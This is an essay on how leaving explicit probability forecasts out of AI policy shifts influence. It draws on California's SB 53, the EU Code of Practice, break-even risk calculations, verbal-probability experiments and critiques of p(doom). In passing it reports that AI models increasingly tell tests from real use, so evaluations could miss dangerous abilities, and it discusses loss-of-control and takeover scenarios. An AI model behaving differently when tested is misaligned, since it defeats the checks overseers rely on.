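# Who gains influence when AI policy abandons explicit quantitative forecasts

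## What it means to make AI policy without forecasts

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence write rules for events that mostly have not happened, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. One way to prepare such rules is to estimate the probability of these events. Many people think governments should not act on such estimates, often because they doubt that anyone has reliable ones. The question is who gains and who loses influence over policy when governments leave the estimates out. Direct evidence from AI is thin, so much of the argument rests on theory or on fields with longer records, such as pandemic control and energy planning.

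California is a real example. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and asked three scholars to lead a group that would advise the state on guardrails. The group's advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), warned of severe and in some cases irreversible harms but said that "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks." It gave no figure, and in the next sentence it said that the state would need ways of governing AI nonetheless. It reported that some experts thought the less proven dangers were decades away, while others thought that harm to whole societies could come within months. Just over three months later California enacted SB 53, a law on large AI developers whose opening findings endorse the group's principles.

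### Explicit and implicit forecasts

An explicit forecast is a stated probability or numerical range for a defined outcome by a defined date, which people can later check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, cites an example from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts. Their median forecast was that training and running AI systems will take 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, which anyone will be able to compare with electricity statistics.

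An implicit forecast is an unstated belief about likelihood that a decision presupposes. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and would halve the chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. If the chance of the accident without the rule is *p*, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × *p* × $1 billion, which exceeds the cost only when *p* is above 20%. That 20% is the break-even probability, the likelihood of harm above which a protective rule is worth its cost. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage, the break-even probability falls to 0.2%. By this reasoning, a legislature that passes the rule acts as though *p* is above the break-even probability, and one that rejects it acts as though *p* is below, even if no member has mentioned a number.

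A vote is only a loose guide to what a lawmaker believes, though, because lawmakers also differ over how to weigh a death against a lost product and how much risk a society should bear. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions. A vote therefore reflects both beliefs and values, which an outsider cannot easily separate. A stated probability would at least show the belief on its own.

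The usual reason for not stating a forecast is that the odds are unknown. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the models or the values at stake. A casino or a life insurer, by contrast, faces risk in the narrow sense, because it knows the odds or can estimate them from long records. Loss of control over AI, meaning that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is a case of deep uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues assign it "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Some of the experts they cite find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Shared evidence does not reliably resolve such disagreements. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and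 looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

People can be deeply uncertain about some aspects of AI's future and still know others fairly well. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power have real predictive value, because they follow from hardware economics and from large sums that informed investors have committed. It is much harder to predict what society will look like after those investments pay off.

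### Three ways of doing without forecasts

"Abandoning forecasts" can mean using no numbers, using scenarios without probabilities, or using test thresholds instead of predictions. A government can combine these approaches, and all of them still involve some prediction.

A policymaker who uses no numbers may still predict in words. AI companies often do this, and Bommasani and colleagues collected several examples. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model might need the safeguards it then reserved for models able to give novices significant help with weapons of mass destruction. In April OpenAI expected its models to cross its own high-risk line for biology "in the near future". In May Anthropic added the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But "substantial probability" would have been just as consistent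 with the opposite outcome. Because nobody can score such forecasts, there is no way to build a record of who makes good ones.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has drawn up four for AI in 2030, reprinted by Bengio and colleagues, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it continues, AI systems can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work in general. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, stresses that the OECD presents these as plausible futures without assignable probabilities and does not think current evidence can exclude any of them. That is reasonable, but it gives a finance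 ministry no guidance on whether to spend more on preparing for the fourth scenario than for the first. Whoever sets the budget will settle that question, and in doing so will make an implicit forecast. Choosing which futures count as plausible already involves a rough judgement of likelihood.

With a test threshold, a company or regulator names a test result in advance and commits to a response if a model reaches it. Bengio and colleagues call this an if-then commitment. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold, but whoever sets it still has to believe that models below it are safe enough and that the test measures what a model will do in the world. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

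Computing thresholds are cruder than test thresholds because they use the amount of arithmetic in training as a proxy for a model's ability. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk, roughly the large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, once its training passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that 5 to 15 companies would face the resulting duties. By the time they finished in 2025, they were warning of estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. The threshold included no stated forecast, but it relied on an implicit one, because it worked as intended only if training runs of that size stayed rare.

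### Milestones and catastrophes

A milestone forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or of how much money, electricity or computing power will go into them by then. A catastrophe forecast is an estimate of the chance of enormous harm. The best-known is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who dismiss p(doom) as guesswork often don't object to milestone forecasts, and people arguing about "forecasting" misunderstand each other when one side means milestones and the other means catastrophe.

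Bengio and colleagues give probabilities for a rapid acceleration in AI progress but not for loss of control. They report a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

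Milestone forecasts are worth treating separately from estimates of p(doom) because milestones arrive every few months, so observers can check the forecasts against them. No AI catastrophe on the scale in question has yet occurred, and individual estimates of its probability vary widely. Milestone forecasts also matter less to the argument about danger than both camps sometimes suppose. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the access to do so. A capability forecast bears directly on only the first of these conditions. A government could accept every published milestone forecast and still have no view on how likely disaster is, or refuse to discuss p(doom) and still plan around the date when AI systems might do a month's work unaided.

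According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the US Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios.

### What current rules require

The nearest thing to a duty to forecast is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act. More than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed it by December 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories must define risk tiers based on what a model can do, estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest tier their models have already reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions".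 This is a milestone forecast, and often an explicit one, although the code does not limit how wide a range may be.

The drafters were more lenient about harm. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, but they may give these estimates in words. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this step as part of a chain that runs from scenarios through model tests to risk estimates. The drafters' list of acceptable formats includes a grid with the entry "probability: unlikely" beside "impact: high". A company can therefore meet the requirement without giving a number, even for catastrophic harm. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must use measurable tiers based on capabilities, and may add risk estimates.

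The companies write these European forecasts themselves and give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to the documents containing them. The chairs of the drafting group complained in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking the frontier of AI development, and they urged the Commission to create a foresight unit. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a later meeting of the Code's signatories, at which participants considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. If that becomes the Commission's main forecast, the Commission will be relying on estimates from the firms it regulates.

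California went less far. In the enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, the legislature defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It attached no probability to "foreseeable" or to "material". The law reaches models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those firms must:

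- publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. None of these duties requires developers to estimate a date or a probability. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. This moved the law further towards harms already done.

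Company safety frameworks follow the same pattern. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of the frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and several rely on if-then commitments. Some include a basic grid of likelihood against impact. There is no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, so any likelihood the developer had in mind tends to stay private.

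AI policy has rarely relied on forecasts, so "abandon" is partly a misnomer. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers in general have underused forecasts, partly because a bare figure does not help them choose. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change it. Sarma and colleagues also call the forecasting infrastructure for AI immature, because too few predictions have resolved to show which forecasters deserve trust. For most governments, the practical choice is whether to start using forecasts. The effects of leaving them out are hard to observe because there is hardly any forecast-based AI policy for comparison.

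### Influence, and whose

Influence is the ability to change what is on the agenda, what happens by default, who must prove what, or the final decision. The California and EU cases show all four. Newsom's veto was a final decision, and the choice of three scholars to lead the advisory group helped set the next agenda. Under SB 53, a developer may release a model by default if it publishes the required reports. Under the EU Code, a signatory must first justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, so the company bears the burden of proof.

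The groups with something to gain or lose include the incumbents, mainly the largest AI developers, which run most of the tests that threshold rules depend on. Smaller firms escape the heaviest duties for now, though the California legislature noted that their models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. Lobbyists represent companies and trade associations, while advocates push for stricter or looser rules on behalf of a cause. Officials have to turn disputed evidence into rules that courts and voters will accept. Forecasters also have a stake, since their standing in policy depends on whether anyone asks for their numbers.

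AI policy affects the wider public, who seldom take part in the technical argument behind it. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% said they were optimistic or excited.

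## The case that dropping forecasts helps insiders and loud advocates

People who want governments to state probabilities argue that outsiders, especially the public, lose influence when officials leave them out. They reason that any decision about a danger depends on a belief about how likely it is, and that nobody can challenge this belief if it goes unstated. In their view, influence then passes to people who can shape beliefs by other means, such as access to ministers, private information or a large audience.

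Nobody has tested this whole argument on AI policy. The claim about unstated beliefs comes from decision theory. The evidence on vague language comes mainly from intelligence work and climate reports, and the claim about who gains relies on an older economic theory of lobbying.

### From a decision to a probability

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses a thought experiment to argue that people have probabilities even when they decline to give them. Suppose a person must choose between two bets for the same prize. One pays out if a certain foreign leader loses power by the end of the year, and the other if an experimenter draws a red marble from an urn of 30 red and 70 black ones. A person who prefers the urn must think the leader's chance of losing power is at most 30%, while one who prefers the first bet must think it is at least 30%. The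 experimenter can then change the mix of marbles until the person no longer cares which bet to take. The share of red marbles then equals the person's probability.

In spring 2011 President Obama's advisers tried to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ran from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and he settled on about 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that four of the reported estimates, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, average 69%. By choosing 50%, Obama in effect gave the low estimates extra weight, although the lowest came from a team whose job was to argue against the evidence. They conclude that analysts who avoid giving a single figure "cannot avoid implying one".

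Defenders of AI forecasting apply the same reasoning to their critics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The defenders reply that people who oppose a rule because they consider the danger negligible have also estimated the risk, without giving a number.

### The break-even probability

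The 20% break-even figure for the $100 million rule came from a calculation that works for any safety rule. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a catastrophe without the rule, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the rule removes and *C* the rule's yearly cost. The rule cuts the expected yearly loss from *pL* to (1 − *r*)*pL*, a saving of *rpL*, so it is worth its cost when

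*rpL* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*rL*).

The break-even probability, *p\**, is *C*/(*rL*). If a rule costs $10 billion a year and removes a fifth of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, *rL* is $2 trillion and *p\** is 0.5% a year. Adopting the rule therefore implies a yearly risk above 0.5%, and rejecting it implies a lower one. Over ten years, a risk of 0.5% a year comes to about 4.9%, which is the figure to compare with forecasts that cover a decade.

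Legislators disagree about *r* as well as about values, which makes a vote an even less reliable guide to their view of *p*. If a legislator puts the yearly risk at 5% but thinks the rule would remove only a hundredth of it, their *p\** is 10%, so voting against the rule makes sense. An opponent of an AI safety law may thus fear AI more than its sponsors do but think the law is useless. This disagreement about *r* complicates the case for publishing *p*, but it also gives the legislature a reason to publish its estimate of *r*.

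US regulators already use calculations of this kind. Executive orders generally require agencies to quantify the costs and benefits of their rules. Where agencies cannot do so, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends "breakeven analysis", in which the agency asks how large the unquantified benefits would have to be to justify the costs (*The Limits of Quantification*, 2014).

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, inferred the probability of a bioterrorist attack from what the government spent to prevent one. According to the magazine Reason, he valued the loss from an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion and noted that the federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid one. He calculated that this spending implied a yearly probability of 1 in 500,000, which is the break-even figure if the research removes the whole risk. If it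 removes only a fifth, the figure is 1 in 100,000. Posner then asserted that the true probability was much higher but did not say how much higher.

The formula also treats each danger on its own. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this fails when a society faces several possible catastrophes at once, because averting all of them may not be worth the cost even if averting each one alone would be. A government that also worries about pandemics and climate change could therefore put the risk from AI above 0.5% and still have grounds for rejecting the rule.

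### Can a person have no probability at all?

Some people who refuse to give a probability may not have one. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) name John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that anyone can assign probabilities to unique events. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official who campaigned for clearer odds, still wanted analysts to reserve the bare word "possible" for important developments whose odds they could not estimate (*Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964). A legislator might likewise think that the odds of losing control over AI can't be estimated, and vote on other grounds, such as fairness or a promise to voters.

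Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the choice still has to be made and that consistent choices imply a probability. They know that real choices often aren't consistent. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people would rather bet on an urn with exactly 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one whose mix they don't know, whichever colour wins the prize. This seems to mean that they put the chances of red and black in the unknown urn both below 50%, which is impossible. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a mistake, but a sceptic can instead conclude that people choose without relying on any single probability. The marble experiment assumes that there is exactly one mix at which the person has no preference. Someone who knows little about the foreign leader might be unable to rank the two bets at any mix between, say, 20 and 60 red marbles.

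Their advice for such cases is to take the midpoint of the range, unless there is a reason to favour part of it. This works better for a range such as 40% to 80% than for the ranges people give for AI catastrophe. Suppose a legislator thinks the yearly risk is between one in a million and 10%. The ordinary midpoint is about 5%, ten times the break-even figure of 0.5%. But a legislator who is unsure of the order of magnitude could just as reasonably take the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, which is about 0.03%, well below break-even. The range does not settle which midpoint to use, so whether the rule passes depends on which one the legislator picks.

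So, given the costs and the value of the losses, a decision is either consistent with a risk on one side of *p\** or made without regard to likelihood. It seems too strong to say that every decision implies one particular probability.

Critics can fairly say that a bound like "above 0.5% a year" is not a forecast, because it does not commit anyone to a figure that later events could discredit. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe about 95% of the time if the true risk were 0.5% a year, and about 60% of the time if it were 5% a year, so a decade without one would tell voters little about who had been right. A bound is still useful for making the decision. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, says break-even analysis is most useful when an agency can identify a lower or upper bound, and a committee arguing about whether the risk is above 0.5% a year at least has a definite question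 to answer.

One practical objection is that officials seldom ask whether a whole policy will work. They compare the available options, as *Review War and Chance*, published in a CIA journal, says in criticising Friedman's book on the subject. If two versions of an AI reporting rule cost the same, the better one has the larger *r*, whatever the value of *p*. The probability *p* matters when deciding whether to have a rule at all, which is still an open question about advanced AI for most of the world's legislatures.

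In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) gives a broader answer to people who think such probabilities are meaningless. If nobody can say anything useful about a policy's likely results, nobody can say that one policy is more likely to succeed than another, and most policy debate becomes pointless. Few critics of AI forecasts would accept that, since they usually recommend policies of their own.

### Words that cannot be wrong

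In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

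Ambiguity of this kind can strengthen people who are already pushing for action, as it did before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, a failed American-backed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro in Cuba. The US military chiefs reported that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Friedman recounts that the officer who wrote the report meant this as a warning and put the chances at roughly three in ten. Supporters of the invasion repeatedly cited the phrase in briefing papers, and President Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan. Writing "30%" might not have stopped the invasion's supporters. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later said he had understood that the chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work, but had supported it because he thought the United States would get no better opportunity.

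Experiments confirm that readers attach very different numbers to the same words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports that contained phrases such as "very unlikely", asked what range of probabilities the writers meant, and compared the answers with the official ranges. The answers overlapped with the official ranges by 32% on average when people saw only the words, and by 66% when the official numbers stood in brackets beside the words. When people instead had a link to a table of definitions, the overlap was only 39%, partly because fewer than half of them clicked on it. People's single best guesses also fell within the official range more often with the bracketed numbers (82%) than with words alone (59%).

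*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a later experiment in which 1,202 people interpreted phrases from NATO's intelligence standard. Numerical ranges, with or without the words, again conveyed the intended probabilities better than words alone. Numbers helped less in climate reports. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier study of sentences from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which the overlap between readers' interpretations and the intended ranges rose from 18.5% with a linked table to only 33.6% with numbers in brackets. Readers' ideology and beliefs about climate change affected how they read the phrases. Many people also have strong prior views about AI, so the gain from adding numbers to AI forecasts may be closer to the smaller gain seen for climate reports.

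Words also work badly for low probabilities, where much of the argument about AI catastrophe takes place. On the American intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. In the worked example above, a yearly risk of 0.4% is a reason to reject the rule and a risk of 4% is a strong reason to adopt it, but both are too small to count as "very unlikely". Participants in the Wintle study also gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official scale does. A campaigner who wants a remote danger to sound serious can therefore gain from using words.

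Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, explain how vague speakers escape correction. "Might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and if the event does not occur, the speaker can say that it almost did or that it is still coming. The people with the largest audiences have the least reason to give up vague language. Tetlock told a panel that when high-status experts give numbers, "The best they can do is tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). On the politics site Good Authority, Sam Winter-Levy and Jacob Trefethen contrasted famous newspaper columnists, whose accuracy nobody knows, with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska with a measured record as a superforecaster. In AI policy, vague language helps company executives who promise that their systems are safe as much as campaigners who warn of disaster.

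A published forecast may still fail to persuade anyone. The percentages in the Abbottabad debate frustrated Obama. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports mixed evidence from survey experiments on national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident. Officials who invent their own figures for AI risk could easily do harm.

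The experiments show that numbers can affect choices, at least among professionals answering a survey, but not that a published probability moves a legislature under pressure from lobbyists. Defenders of forecasts can reply that a number can be useful even if it persuades no one, because it gives opponents something definite to dispute and later hold against the forecaster. There is modest evidence that officials can get used to numbers. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its verbal judgements. Staff resisted at first, but according to the account that Wintle and colleagues cite, they grew accustomed to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

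### Private knowledge and organised interests

An AI developer that orders data centres years in advance has to predict what its models will be able to do and what customers will pay for them. It also sees test results for unreleased models before outsiders do. If the government publishes no forecast, a lobbyist can tell a committee that a danger is remote, and the members have no public estimate to check the claim against. This part of the argument is an inference from the firms' position, since outsiders cannot compare the firms' private forecasts with their public statements. The private forecasts may also be poor, because a company that has spent heavily on data centres has its own reasons to believe in rapid progress.

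Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. This explains why firms would press such an advantage harder than the public would resist it. Suppose five developers split the $10 billion yearly cost of the rule in the worked example, and the true risk is 1% a year. The rule is then worth $20 billion a year, twice its cost. If all the benefit went to Americans, it would come to about $60 a person each year, while each developer would lose $2 billion. A developer therefore has good reason to hire lobbyists, while a citizen has little reason even to read the bill, because the benefit is small and comes whether or not they campaign for it.

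George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. His evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where railways had longer hauls, which trucks threatened less.

Olson and Stigler did not write about forecasts, but their arguments are relevant because an official estimate informs people who would never gather the information themselves. A journalist or an opposition member can quote "1% a year, against a break-even of 0.5%" without employing an analyst. Organised interests can respond by paying for their own estimates, or by moving the dispute to *r* and *L*. A few committed donors can also fund a campaign about extinction risk, or one against regulation, on behalf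 of millions who give nothing. By Olson's reasoning, well-organised advocates should therefore gain as well as industry.

When the two sides are evenly matched, vague claims about risk may leave both unable to convince undecided legislators. The law then stays as it is, since changing it usually takes a majority. Where no AI safety law exists, that suits developers who oppose one. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 spared California's developers its duties, although there is no evidence that a stated probability would have changed his mind. If the law already forbade companies to release a model until they had shown it to be safe, the same deadlock would work against them. Leaving out the numbers therefore favours whoever benefits from the existing law, which is not always the incumbents.

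Publishing forecasts would also shift influence. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes forecasting tournaments that would help decide who gets "louder voices in policy debates". Some of the influence columnists and lobbyists now hold would then go to people with good forecasting records, who are also unelected.

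## The case that forecasts give power to forecasters

Critics of AI forecasting want to keep quantitative forecasts out of policy because they shift influence to unelected forecasters. These critics can accept that vagueness helps insiders and still object to giving authority to a small, closely connected group whose estimates nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor base this objection on what a government owes the people it regulates, while the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz bases it on how predictions affect the people who believe them.

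### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops a company from releasing a model for others to download and modify owes an explanation to the company and to everyone who would have used the model, because they can't ignore the ban. If officials justify it by a 10% chance of human extinction, they have to explain where the 10% comes from, which only the forecaster can tell them.

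Most risk estimates come from comparable past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer can justify a driver's premium by pointing to the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge the main unknowns, which are whether a superintelligent AI will exist and whether people will lose control of it.

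A good theory can help people estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Some estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control it.

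Without past cases or a theory to work from, forecasters rely on judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly generic speculation about superintelligent machines, with no quantitative models behind it.

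Suppose a restriction on AI development were justified only if this risk exceeded 1%. The AI experts' median forecast would justify the restriction, and the superforecasters' would not. Whoever chose the panel would have settled the question, although the decision would seem to follow from the numbers. Track records do not obviously help to choose between the panels. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that exposing a forecaster who overestimates very rare events would take an impractically long record.

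Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the figures add authority without adding evidence. Experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which politicians then treat as vague impressions. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom), or estimated probability of AI catastrophe, was only 15%. That is about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of an optimist. An official who took such numbers literally might do more harm. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would seem to justify almost any restriction, including a halt to AI development.

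*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that the effects of a policy are as uncertain as the probability of disaster. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers might make a catastrophe more likely, because many products would then share the same weaknesses. In the break-even formula, even the sign of *r*, the share of the risk that a rule removes, would then be in doubt. The essay also reports that many of the scholars who fought SB 1047 did so because they thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority by acting on premises that opponents did not share. This is the impression of the essay's two writers, who were on one side of that fight.

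### What the legitimacy argument leaves open

The principle applies to less of AI policy than it first seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection however large the risk turns out to be. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they demand the strongest justification for measures that act before anyone has demonstrated harm, that burden companies rather than the people who misuse their products, or that bypass normal lawmaking. SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, would probably meet their standard, but a licensing system for new models would be much harder to justify.

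Within that scope, the principle counts just as strongly against warnings in words. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk for its bluntness, though they reject its substance. The statement is a single sentence with no probability in it. A legislature that restricted AI because of it would also be acting on a belief that reasonable people reject, and citizens would have even less to examine than if it had used the tournament's figures. The argument therefore applies to any unjustified belief about danger, and removing the number makes such a belief less impressive without making it better justified.

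By Friedman's argument, the uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay questioned how they could be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of evidence on people who want to restrict freedom, but that is a view about fairness and does not show that the danger is small.

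Another commenter pointed out a problem for defenders of forecasts. The break-even calculation needs the probability of disaster *without* the rule, which is harder to define for AI than for an asteroid, where forecasters can leave out human action. People build AI, and companies try to make it controllable even without a rule, because customers want products that do as they ask. A forecaster who gives a p(doom) of 5% might therefore be assuming a great deal of safety work or very little, and a legislature cannot use the figure in the calculation without knowing which.

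Publishing the method would help with this and with the worry about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor would have forecasters keep publishing, but with a clear account of the evidence and process behind each forecast. They commend the 2022 tournament for providing one and advise policymakers to ignore surveys that give only aggregate results. Citizens can then examine the reasons for a forecast, though they may still find them weak, as Narayanan and Kapoor found the tournament's.

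Some forecasters are also trying to build a reference class out of smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research on superforecasters, in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Observers can count the smaller losses as they occur. For the largest, the forecasts were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The small cases are a guide to the large ones only if the same process produces both, as it does with asteroids. If an AI takeover would work quite differently from a costly software failure, a good record of forecasting such failures would not justify trusting a forecast of takeover.

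Narayanan and Kapoor think that lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, need less justification. They also accept milestone forecasts, on which forecasters can build a record, but they object to how the milestones are defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people had collectively given a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it nearly useless for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams. Milestones also cause less disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, found that people who disagree sharply about AI's long-term course largely share the same near-term expectations.

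Narayanan and Kapoor say that catastrophe forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, and object only to their use in public policy. A developer could then gain influence by planning around an estimate that legislators had excluded from their own deliberations about that developer.

### Predictions as bids for power

People make forecasts for many reasons besides informing a decision, including small talk, attention and reputation, according to Harford. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, became well known by advertising his successes, though his method, inspired by Isaac Newton, did not work especially well. Harford also retells a story from Véliz's book *Prophecy* (2026). King Louis XI of France was alarmed that his astrologer had correctly predicted a death at court. Louis planned to have him killed but first asked him when he would die. The astrologer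 said he would die three days before the king, and Louis let him live.

Véliz thinks many modern forecasts work in the same way. She calls predictions "often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge", in a passage from her book quoted in Martin Cohen's review for The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the rain. Her clearest example is hiring. If many employers use similar software and it rates someone unemployable, they all turn that person down, and the software's makers can then point to the person's unemployment as proof of its accuracy.

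Véliz applies this to AI companies. In Véliz and Green (2026), a podcast conversation about the book, she says that an executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything is trying to persuade listeners, not to work out whether this is true. The executive wants them to believe it, fear missing out and buy the product, which makes the forecast come true. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she calls such talk "marketing, not science". She does accept forecasts about whole populations for purposes such as public health.

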